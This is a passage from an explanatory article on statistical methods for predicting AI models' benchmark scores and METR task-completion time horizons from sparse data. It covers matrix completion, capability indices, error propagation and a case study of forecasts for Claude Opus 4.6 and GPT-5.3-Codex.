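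This method needs a nearly complete table. In the data that Ruan and colleagues used, fewer than 5% of the benchmark scores were missing. To run the method on publicly reported scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to fill in the gaps first. Its median error was 5.9 points when they used only the eight benchmarks with the most scores, and 12.2 points when they filled in the entire table. BenchPress's median error on the same cells was 4.6 points. The test conditions suit BenchPress, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the older method is better for predicting a much stronger model's performance from that of weaker ones.

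A newer approach trains a neural network to do general-purpose matrix completion. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) present MatrixFormer, which was trained on more than a million artificial tables with various patterns and gaps. It fills in a new table in one pass, with no further training. They tested it on four of Smola's tables by holding out a tenth of the models at a time and revealing those models' scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks. They compared it with Smola's predictor, a simple regression based on the correlations between benchmarks.

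| Table | Cells filled | MatrixFormer's error | Simple regression's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier BenchPress table | 34% | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 31% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Text-embedding models | 77% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.29 | 0.27 |

These errors are in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores, with 15 benchmarks selected. MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables, and the simple regression was as good or slightly better on the two fuller ones. On the earlier BenchPress table, the most relevant one here, the regression was hardly better than guessing each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer's errors were about a quarter smaller than the regression's, but still large. Any given model probably had no scores on most of the 15 selected benchmarks, so the predictions may have relied on about five real scores. Saha and colleagues used the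 BenchPress data but didn't compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress method, so it isn't known which is more accurate.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' actual answers, whereas all the methods above use only their total scores. It converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similarly two models answer similar questions, so the models don't need to have been tested on the same ones. To predict a model's missing score, it averages the scores of the five models whose answers are most like that model's.

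They compared this with low-rank matrix completion, prepared as in BenchPress, and made the task harder by excluding all other models from the target's developer. On 18 tasks from HELM, with ten models to learn from, the average error was 12.0 points using answers and 13.9 using matrix completion. With all 93 models, the errors were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.5. The answers helped more on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, where combining the two methods gave an error 28% lower than matrix completion alone, even with all 45 models.

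Stored answers are therefore most valuable when few models have been tested, which is also when matrix completion has the least data. But Helm and colleagues note that most large public leaderboards publish only scores, not the answers. Developers and evaluators who keep their own records could use the method now, but someone working from published announcements can't.

### Models unlike those in the table

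All the methods so far rely on a model's resemblance to earlier models, so they should have trouble with a model unlike any of them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this on a related problem in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They predicted each target model's score on a full benchmark from its results on only 50 of the questions and other models' complete results. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark.

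The methods worked well when the target models were a random sample. The simplest estimate of a model's full score is the percentage of the 50 questions it got right. A regression that learned from other models how results on those questions relate to the full score reduced the error by 37% on average. Elaborate ways of choosing the questions added little.

Most of the methods no longer beat the simple percentage when the targets were the best models and the methods learned only from weaker ones. This is the situation when a developer releases a new leading model. Across the experiments, the less a model's answers resembled those of the earlier models, the larger the errors were.

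Zhang and colleagues predicted a model's score on a benchmark from a sample of that benchmark's questions, while BenchPress predicts it from scores on other benchmarks. Their error figures therefore don't apply to BenchPress, though the reason for the failure probably does. Suppose older models score around 5% on a hard benchmark, with an average logit of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a new model is usually two standard deviations above average, BenchPress starts from a logit of −2 and predicts about 12%. A real score of 40% would be more than five standard deviations above average. If no earlier model has made such a jump, the table contains no pattern that BenchPress could use to predict it.

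When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to predict scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores each, the errors were larger if it had learned only from the oldest third than if it had learned from the middle third. Among the 27 new releases, the two with the largest errors after five known scores were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 7.5 points, and DeepSeek-R1, at 7.2. Both were early reasoning models, and BenchPress had fewer than 30 older models to learn from when predicting their scores. Two cases don't prove much, but one would expect larger errors for models like these.

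High-scoring models were easier to predict overall, but in that test the table still included other strong models. A model that performs about as well as three competitors with many known scores is easy to predict, even if all four are the best in the world. It is harder to predict the first model to move clearly ahead. Nobody has tested BenchPress on a larger jump than those in its table, and the test on new releases stopped at GPT-5.1.

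Running a small part of the benchmark gives much better protection. Zhang and colleagues found one method that kept beating the simple percentage even for stronger models, although the gains were modest. It uses other models' results to predict the target's answer to every question, and then uses the questions the target has really answered to correct those predictions:

estimate = score on the questions run + (share of questions not run) × (average prediction for those not run − average prediction for those run)

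Suppose a model answers 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions and gets 60% right. Predictions learned from weaker models average 50% on those 50 questions and 46% on the other 450. The predictions are too low for this model, but they suggest that the other 450 questions are about 4 points harder. Those questions make up 90% of the benchmark, so the estimated full score is 60 − 0.9 × 4 = 56.4%. Only the difference between the two averages affects the estimate, so an error that shifts both equally cancels out. *CollabEval* (2026) combines this kind of correction with matrix completion, which fills in missing results question by question, and gives a confidence interval for the corrected score.

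This option is available only to people who can run the model. Someone who has only published scores has no direct results for an empty cell, so they can't check or correct the prediction. For those who can run the model, asking 50 random questions is usually the better choice on a cheap question-and-answer test. If the true score is 50%, the percentage correct on those questions has a median error of about 5 points, about the same as BenchPress achieved when it knew half of a model's scores. Sampling questions also works equally well for a model that is nothing like its predecessors. Matrix completion is more useful for agent benchmarks, where even 50 tasks can be expensive, and for models that outsiders can no longer run.

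A filled-in score for a new leading model estimates what the model would get if it followed the pattern of earlier ones. This estimate is reasonable for a benchmark on which many models have been tested and the new model's competitors already have middling scores. But it is a poor guide to performance on a hard benchmark that every earlier model has failed, which is often what people most want to know when a new model comes out.

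## Predicting METR's time horizon from other benchmarks

People often want to know a new model's time horizon before METR has measured it. METR runs a model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and its reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some releases, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. As of September 2026, the page listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

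The methods described so far predict percentages. A time horizon is a length of time, so predicting a time horizon from benchmark scores takes a second step.

### Turning capability into minutes

Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate on their one-number scale and a time horizon from METR, and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They used the logarithm because time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, while estimated capability has risen by a steady amount each year. Under this fit, each one-point increase in capability multiplies the predicted horizon by the same factor.

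They fitted the line to a random 60% of the models and kept the other 40% to test it. The result was:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability here is on the WinoGrande scale, where GPT-5 is at 2.65. The formula doesn't include a unit, but comparing its results with measured values for a few well-known models shows that it gives minutes. The measured values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons.

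| Model | Capability | Result of the formula | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | about 50 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 3 hours |

(METR's page also gives 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, apparently from an earlier set of tasks.) The close match confirms the unit but is weak evidence of accuracy, because Ho and colleagues probably used most of these models to fit or test the line.

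A small error in estimated capability can greatly change the predicted time horizon. An error of 0.2 units changes the prediction by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.2), or about 2.1. GPT-5's predicted horizon is 3 hours at a capability of 2.65, but it would be 6.3 hours at 2.85 and under 1.5 hours at 2.45. An error of 0.2 is easy to make. It equals about 5 ECI points, and in the earlier example with models A, B and C, a capability estimated from one score had a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The ten best models in the 2025 paper were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so their predicted horizons differ by at most a factor of about two.

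### Five ECI points per doubling

When the ECI came out, Epoch AI gave a simpler rule that a gain of 5 points went with about one doubling of the time horizon. The formula gives a similar figure of about 4.5 points per doubling, since a doubling takes ln(2) / 3.69 = 0.188 units and one unit is about 24 ECI points. The difference hardly matters for two models with similar scores, but for a model 20 points above the reference model, the rule multiplies the horizon by 16 and the formula by 22.

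The rule still seems to hold for models that METR can measure well. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, that means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Kwa and colleagues found signs that the doubling time had shortened from seven months to about four in 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) still used 5 points per doubling, for the 80% time horizon.

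The rule is harder to check for the newest models, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 had an ECI of 161.6 that month. If we start from GPT-5, which had an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of 3 hours, the rule gives Claude Opus 5 a time horizon of 15 hours. Using the formula's 4.5 points per doubling instead gives 18 hours.

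The line may also not be straight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

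If Fithian is right, a small gain in capability should lengthen the horizon a lot in the 2-to-30-minute range and less above it. A straight line fitted to models from both ranges would be too steep above 30 minutes and would tend to overestimate new models' horizons. Leaving out models with horizons below 30 minutes would avoid this, but the line would be fitted to fewer models.

### How well the line fits

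Ho and colleagues' predictions had an R² of 0.85 on the models they had held out for testing. They also tried to predict the time horizon from one benchmark at a time. They tested 18 of their 38 benchmarks this way, because the other 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined capability scale | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
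| Median of the 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

An R² value can be converted into a typical error in the predicted horizon. Suppose the logarithms of the tested models' horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two thirds of the models are within a factor of 4.5 of the middle. With an R² of 0.85, predictions are then typically off by a factor of 1.8, and with an R² of 0.62, by a factor of 2.5.

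Predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had a negative R², meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because METR's tasks are also mostly software work.

FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 is weak evidence for using FrontierMath alone instead of the combined scale, because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. With the same 60/40 split, the line would have been fitted to six models and tested on four. Four points can easily fall close to a line by luck. By the usual approximation, an R² of 0.97 on four points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to almost 1.

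FrontierMath also stands out partly because it was the best of 18 benchmarks. Six single benchmarks beat the combined scale, but all six had 13 models or fewer, about half as many as the combined scale. Small samples produce the most extreme results, so the top benchmark is likely to be one that has few models and did well partly by chance. Ho and colleagues make the same point about sample size. A fairer comparison would test the combined scale on the same ten models.

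The 0.85 is not very precise either. It seems to come from about ten test models, and the same approximation gives a range of 0.5 to 0.96. Time horizons also rise strongly with release date, so a prediction based on the date alone would do quite well on a mix of old and new models. So the fit is decent evidence that the combined scale can separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but much weaker evidence that it can separate two models released in the same month.

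### Anthropic's internal index

The best-known forecasts of this kind use the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic first published it in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Alexander Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, explains that Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from its internal benchmarks. The system card shows the values only as points on a graph, so Barry had to read them off the graph.

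An AECI of 155 isn't equivalent to an ECI of 155 because the two indices use different benchmarks. Outsiders can't see the internal benchmarks or refit the scale without them. Anthropic's set of benchmarks also changes between launches. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic used 11 evaluations for that model's estimate, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

The first version of the AECI also had a scaling error. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130, but Anthropic had given that value to the October 2024 model of the same name. Anthropic corrected the mistake in the Opus 4.7 system card. The October model is 0.16 units stronger on Ho and colleagues' scale, so AECI values near 130 would have been about 4 points too low. Epoch AI's rule, applied to those values, would have underestimated the time horizon by almost half.

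Barry avoided this problem by fitting a new line between AECI values and METR's time horizons, using models that had both. Shifting or stretching the whole index doesn't affect the predictions, because the fitted line adjusts to match. For the 50% time horizon, the R² was above 0.99.

When the Opus 4.8 system card came out, Barry repeated the analysis in AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. All the values on the graph had changed slightly, and Barry took this to mean that Anthropic had recalculated them with the 11 evaluations.

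| Model | 50% horizon, first fit | 50% horizon, refit | 80% horizon, first fit | 80% horizon, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 hours | – | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours |

Using a different set of benchmarks lowered the predictions for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview by 15% to 18%. That change is small compared with the other errors in these forecasts, but a reader could not have told from the very high R² that the predictions depended this much on the choice of benchmarks.

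In May 2026 METR reported that Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon above 16 hours, which is too long for METR to estimate accurately, and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam gives the 80% figure as about 4 hours. Barry's first prediction for the 80% horizon, 5.5 hours, was 1.8 times METR's value. At 5 index points per doubling, an error of about 4 points would produce that difference. The refitted value of 4.6 hours is closer, but Barry calculated it after METR published its result, so only the 5.5-hour figure was a forecast.

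Barry argues that the comparison is unfair because it involves two versions of the model. METR tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index value was for the version it announced on April 7. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, so a similar gap in software work is plausible and could explain the forecast's entire error. The most prominent forecast made with this method therefore hasn't been properly tested, which would require a METR result for the April version.

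METR used the index in November 2026 to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reads a trend of about 29 points a year from METR's graph, which includes unreleased models. At 5 points per doubling, time horizons would double about every two months at that pace, compared with every four months at Epoch AI's 14 points a year. But the 5-point rule comes from public models on Epoch AI's scale, and a point on Anthropic's scale may not represent the same gain in time horizon.

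### Adding up the errors

Any error in the capability estimate carries over to the predicted horizon. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5 ran from 158.9 to 164.7. Under the 5-point rule, with GPT-5 at 3 hours, the low end gives a horizon of 10 hours and the high end gives 23. This range doesn't account for error in the rule itself or for models that fall off the line.

Real models scatter around the line. If the typical scatter is a factor of 1.8, as in the example above, it amounts to 0.84 doublings. The position of the line is uncertain too, because a limited number of models determine it:

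standard error of the line = scatter × √(1/n + d²/S)

Here n is the number of models in the fit, d is the distance between the new model's capability and the average capability of those models, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The d² term makes extrapolation risky, because even a small error in the line's slope has a larger effect on the prediction the further the new model is from the average.

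Suppose we fit the line to ten models spaced evenly from ECI 130 to ECI 150. The line's standard error is 0.27 doublings at ECI 140, 0.49 at 150, and 0.87 at 160, which is more than the scatter of individual models.

If the errors are independent, their variances add. The table below assumes a standard error of 4.5 ECI points for a model with one score and 1.8 points for a model with many scores, which matches an interval 6 points wide.

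| New model | Combined standard error | 90% range around the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ECI 140, many scores | 0.95 doublings | divide or multiply by 3.0 |
| ECI 160, many scores | 1.27 doublings | divide or multiply by 4.2 |
| ECI 160, one score | 1.51 doublings | divide or multiply by 5.6 |

For a model at 160, the 5-point rule predicts 12 hours. The range is about 3 to 50 hours with many scores, and about 2 to 67 hours with one. (These ranges are slightly too wide, because the scatter around the line already includes some error in the capability estimates of the models used to fit it.)

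The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues above 150. No formula can account for the chance that the line bends there, as Fithian's result suggests it might, or that a new training method improves benchmark scores more than performance on long tasks.

Such errors grow quickly in long-range forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their central capability of about 4.4 units gives roughly 1,900 hours in the formula, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published figure therefore makes sense only as calendar weeks, and a reader who took it as working weeks would understate the forecast several times over.

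### The limits of METR's tasks

METR can check a prediction only if it has tasks of about the right length. It estimates a time horizon from the curve of a model's success rate against task length, so it needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks the model usually fails. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can conclude that its horizon is long but can hardly set an upper limit on it.

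In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The increase was soon insufficient because the longest task takes about 30 hours and very few take more than 16. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Barry's predictions of 40.3 and 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview were longer than any task in the set, so METR could not have confirmed either.

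The uncertainty also affects the fitted line. A model like Opus 4.6 is at the top of the data, where a single point has the most effect on the slope, and its horizon could be less than half or more than five times the central estimate. The line is fitted to the central estimates as if they were exact. An R² above 0.99 is higher than such uncertain measurements justify, so some of the agreement must be luck.

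The 80% time horizon is easier to check than the 50% one. It is about a fifth as long in Kwa and colleagues' data and about a seventh as long in Barry's predictions, so it stayed within the range of METR's tasks for longer. If a forecast gives both horizons, at least the 80% figure can be tested.

METR also revises its past values. According to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, correcting a mistake in its statistical method lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A line fitted to the uncorrected values would be slightly too steep.

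ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the estimates of how long METR's tasks take humans. METR bases these times mostly on successful attempts, and taking failed attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the number of ECI points per doubling should be more reliable than any predicted time horizon in hours.

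METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff judged none of the results useful.

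The longer tasks in the newer set can test predictions that the earlier set could not. But a line fitted to the earlier time horizons predicts results on the earlier tasks, so comparing an old forecast with a new measurement first requires checking that models measured on both sets get similar horizons.

Even an accurate prediction applies only to the kind of work METR tests. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Naam compared horizons predicted from the ECI with figures for real work inside AI companies, at an 80% success rate. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could handle and 41 times as long as the tasks Google's models could handle.

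Some of that gap arises because METR's human times mostly come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that counts as three hours on METR's scale might take an experienced employee 10 to 36 minutes.

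## When one result decides the prediction

When a model has only a few scores, a single one can largely determine its capability estimate. How informative a score is depends on the benchmark's slope and noise level, and on how close the score is to 0% or 100%.

Under Epoch AI's noise formula, scores scatter around an expected score p with a standard deviation of 2 × noise level × √(p × (1 − p)). Near that point, the curve rises by slope × p × (1 − p) for each capability point. Dividing the scatter by the steepness gives the error in capability points:

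standard error = 2 × noise level / (slope × √(p × (1 − p)))

A program that combines several scores gives each a weight of one divided by its squared standard error:

weight ≈ slope² × p × (1 − p) / (4 × noise level²)

The formula is approximate because it treats the curve as straight near the score and assumes the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise are known. Doubling the slope quadruples the weight, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter. The table shows the standard errors for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, assuming a noise level of 10 percentage points for both.

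| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Weight compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.9 points | 100% |
| 90% | 8.3 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| 98% | 17.9 points | 6.8 points | 8% |

If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, one ARC-AGI score would count for as much as seven WeirdML scores at the same level. The table also helps explain why Epoch AI requires four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. A score of 0.1 or 0.9 still has 36% of the maximum weight, but the weight falls quickly outside that range.

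A benchmark measures capability precisely over only part of its score range. In one calculation with Epoch AI's public code, a score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies an ECI of 176, give or take 4, which is about five times less precise.

These figures correspond to a slope of about 0.2 and noise of just under 4 percentage points, assumed to be the same at every score. Epoch AI's formula, in which the noise shrinks near 100%, would give an error of about 1.7 rather than 4 at a score of 95%. The error of 0.75 may be too small. The noise level is estimated from how far all the tested models' scores fall from the curve, and many of those models presumably scored close to zero on such a hard test, where scores have little room to scatter. Even if 0.75 is right, it covers only scatter around this benchmark's curve,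 so it doesn't show that the model performs at 161.6 on other kinds of work.

A leading model's most precise score is often on the newest and hardest benchmark, because the model is close to 100% on the older ones. Usually, few other models have been tested on that benchmark, so its difficulty and slope are uncertain. The score with the most weight may therefore be the hardest to convert reliably into an estimate of capability.

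### How far one score moves an estimate

The influence of a score is how far the estimate moves when we remove or change that score. Suppose a model's four scores imply capabilities of 150, 151, 149 and 162. With equal weights, the estimate is 153. Without the last score it is 150, so that score's influence is 3 points. If we give the last score double weight because it is more precise, the estimate is 154.8 and the influence is 4.8 points.

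For a weighted average, there is a simple formula:

influence = score's share of the total weight × (capability it implies − estimate from the other scores)

The last score implies a capability 12 points above the others' estimate. With equal weights, it has a quarter of the total weight, so it raises the estimate by 3 points. If it counts double, its share is two fifths and it raises the estimate by 4.8 points. A score needs both a large share and a large disagreement to have much influence. Among 20 equally weighted scores, the same 12-point disagreement would move the estimate by only 0.6 points.

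The estimate of 153 could still have a narrow error bar. Suppose each benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 5 percentage points, and all four scores are near 50%. Each score then has a standard error of 2 points, and their average has a standard error of 1. The 90% interval runs from 151.4 to 154.6, which doesn't include 150, the estimate we get by removing one score.

The interval is narrow because it depends on how noisy the benchmarks usually are, not on whether these four scores agree. Epoch AI's method estimates each benchmark's noise from all the models tested on it, so one model's surprising result hardly changes the estimate. An interval based on the scatter of the four implied capabilities would run from about 146 to 160. Bootstrapping would also reveal the problem, because about 32% of the random samples would leave out the 162, so many of the refitted estimates would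 be close to 150.

### The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. A forecaster tried to predict the two models' time horizons before METR published them. In an informal poll, the forecaster's Twitter followers predicted an average of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The forecaster started from Epoch AI's data, added scores from four newer benchmarks because some recent models had few other scores, and refitted the capability scale. The final fit used ten benchmarks, all of them difficult reasoning tests or tests of agents. The forecaster then fitted a regression to predict time horizon from capability, using eight models from 2025 that METR had already measured, and gave more weight to the more capable ones, reasoning that a new model would resemble them most.

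GPT-5.3-Codex had only three scores and Opus 4.6 had four:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a computer's command line | 65% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | Software engineering | scored | no score |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | scored | no score |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | no score | scored |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | no score | scored |
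| SWE-bench Verified (command line only) | Software engineering | no score | scored |

Both models were tested on Terminal-Bench with the same agent software, and Codex was ahead by a margin too small to mean much. But the forecast put Opus's time horizon far above Codex's, mostly because of Opus's score on ARC-AGI-2. The fit estimated that ARC-AGI-2 was the hardest of the ten benchmarks, so a high score on it implied a very high capability. The prediction for Codex was close to what the followers had expected.

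The forecaster didn't believe the result, suspecting that both developers had published the scores that made their models look good. Anthropic's models had also tended to fall slightly short of this method's predictions, while several of OpenAI's had exceeded them. The forecaster personally guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex, much closer together than the fit's estimates.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Briefly's *Google germinates Gemini 3.1 Pro in ongoing AI model race*. The forecaster added the new scores on February 20 and refitted everything. ARC-AGI-2 now looked easier relative to the other benchmarks, and SWE-Bench Pro looked harder. This lowered the estimate for Opus, which had been tested on ARC-AGI-2, and raised the estimate for Codex, which had been tested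 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had a new score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest predicted horizon, at 11 hours. The forecaster trusted this prediction somewhat more because Google had published many scores, including a fairly weak one on GDPval-AA. But Gemini 3 Pro's horizon had been 18.5% below its fitted value, so the forecaster expected Gemini 3.1 Pro to fall short of its prediction too.

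### What METR measured

METR added Opus 4.6 and Codex to its results page on the same day as the forecaster's revision. *AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) records the first values as 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex. On March 3, METR corrected the mistake in its statistical method, which lowered both values. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists the corrected values with their intervals. METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, at about 5.8 hours.

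| Model | Followers' average | Forecaster's first guess | Fit with Gemini 3.1 Pro | METR's 50% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | slightly below Codex | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | slightly above Opus | 5.8 hours (3.2 to 14) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 11 hours | about 5.8 hours |

The original fit, which the forecaster distrusted, correctly ranked Opus above Codex. Opus's measured horizon was about twice as long. The revised fit, which used more data, reversed the order and predicted nearly twice the measured horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A high ARC-AGI-2 score moved the prediction in the right direction for Opus but made it much too high for Gemini. The forecaster's adjustments for selective reporting didn't help much, because they lowered the prediction that turned out to be more accurate.

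The one benchmark that Opus and Codex shared, Terminal-Bench 2.0, also wrongly put Codex ahead. With a slope of 0.1, Codex's lead in capability would be less than 1 point using scores from matching agent software, but about 6 points using the developers' own scores, which Donahue gives as 77.3% for Codex and 65.4% for Opus. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also seems to be a poor predictor of time horizons, since Donahue found an R² of only 0.17, though from just four models.

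METR's estimate for Opus depends heavily on a few results. When METR left out its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, Opus's 50% time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). For most other models, the change was only 5% to 10%.

Almost all of Opus's drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The tasks are public, so the model could have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR considers the scores legitimate and sees the episode as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

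If METR had used only its private tasks, the forecaster's guess of 8.7 hours for Opus would have been too high instead of too low. Opus would probably still have been ahead of Codex, but by much less. METR's rough correction for errors in the estimated lengths of its tasks lowered Opus's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes with all the tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private ones. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and it would affect other models too. Still, the measurement is too imprecise to show which forecast was best.

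### How a result affects other models

Opus's ARC-AGI-2 score affected the forecast directly, by raising the estimate for Opus. Gemini's scores changed the estimated difficulty of benchmarks that Opus and Codex had been tested on, which indirectly affected the estimates for those two models.

The size of an indirect effect depends on the new result's share of the evidence about the benchmark's difficulty and on the benchmark's share of the evidence about the affected model. Suppose two models have taken a benchmark, and a third then gets a score that implies a difficulty 18 points below the current estimate. If all three results have equal weight, the estimated difficulty falls by a third of 18, or 6 points. If one of the first two models has four equally weighted scores, including its score on this benchmark, its estimated capability falls by a quarter of 6, or 1.5 points.

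If another benchmark's difficulty rises by 6 points at the same time, a model that has that benchmark as one of its three scores gains 2 points. The difference between the two models then changes by 3.5 points, enough to turn a 3-point lead into a 0.5-point deficit. This is roughly what happened to Opus and Codex, although the true sizes of the changes are unknown.

With more data, the indirect effect almost disappears. If 40 models had already taken the benchmark, the new score would lower its estimated difficulty by about 0.4 points. The capability estimate for a model with 15 scores would then change by 0.03 points.

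A surprising result can also change a benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's logit was 2.0 higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. With a slope of 0.1, that implies a gain of 20 capability points. If the two models' other scores put them only 8 points apart, the program can fit the jump better with a steeper slope of 0.25. A model that scored 69% on ARC-AGI-2, about what Donahue lists for Opus, would then be 3 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 8.

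When few models have taken a benchmark, an unexpectedly high score could mean that the model is strong or that the benchmark is easy. The fit usually raises its estimate of the model's capability and lowers its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. The score then has less direct influence on that model's capability estimate, but the change in estimated difficulty also affects the estimates for every other model that took the benchmark.

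### Leaving out each score

The simplest check is to remove one score at a time, refit the whole scale and see how far the estimate moves. The refit needs to include the benchmarks as well as the model, because otherwise the check would miss every indirect effect of removing a score. In the four-score example, the estimates range from 150 to 154.3, and the lowest comes from removing the 162. The same check would have flagged Opus's ARC-AGI-2 score in February.

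Finding the indirect effects in the February forecast would have required removing other models' scores as well as those of Opus and Codex. For example, removing an older model's ARC-AGI-2 score and checking whether Opus and Codex changed places would have tested how well the data determined that benchmark's difficulty. These checks can't show how an unreleased model will change the fit.

Removing one score at a time can also miss two unusual scores that are close to each other. Suppose the implied capabilities are 150, 151, 162 and 163. The average is 156.5, and removing any single score changes it by only about 2 points. Removing both high scores lowers it by 6 points. Such pairs are likely in benchmark data because many of the tests are related.

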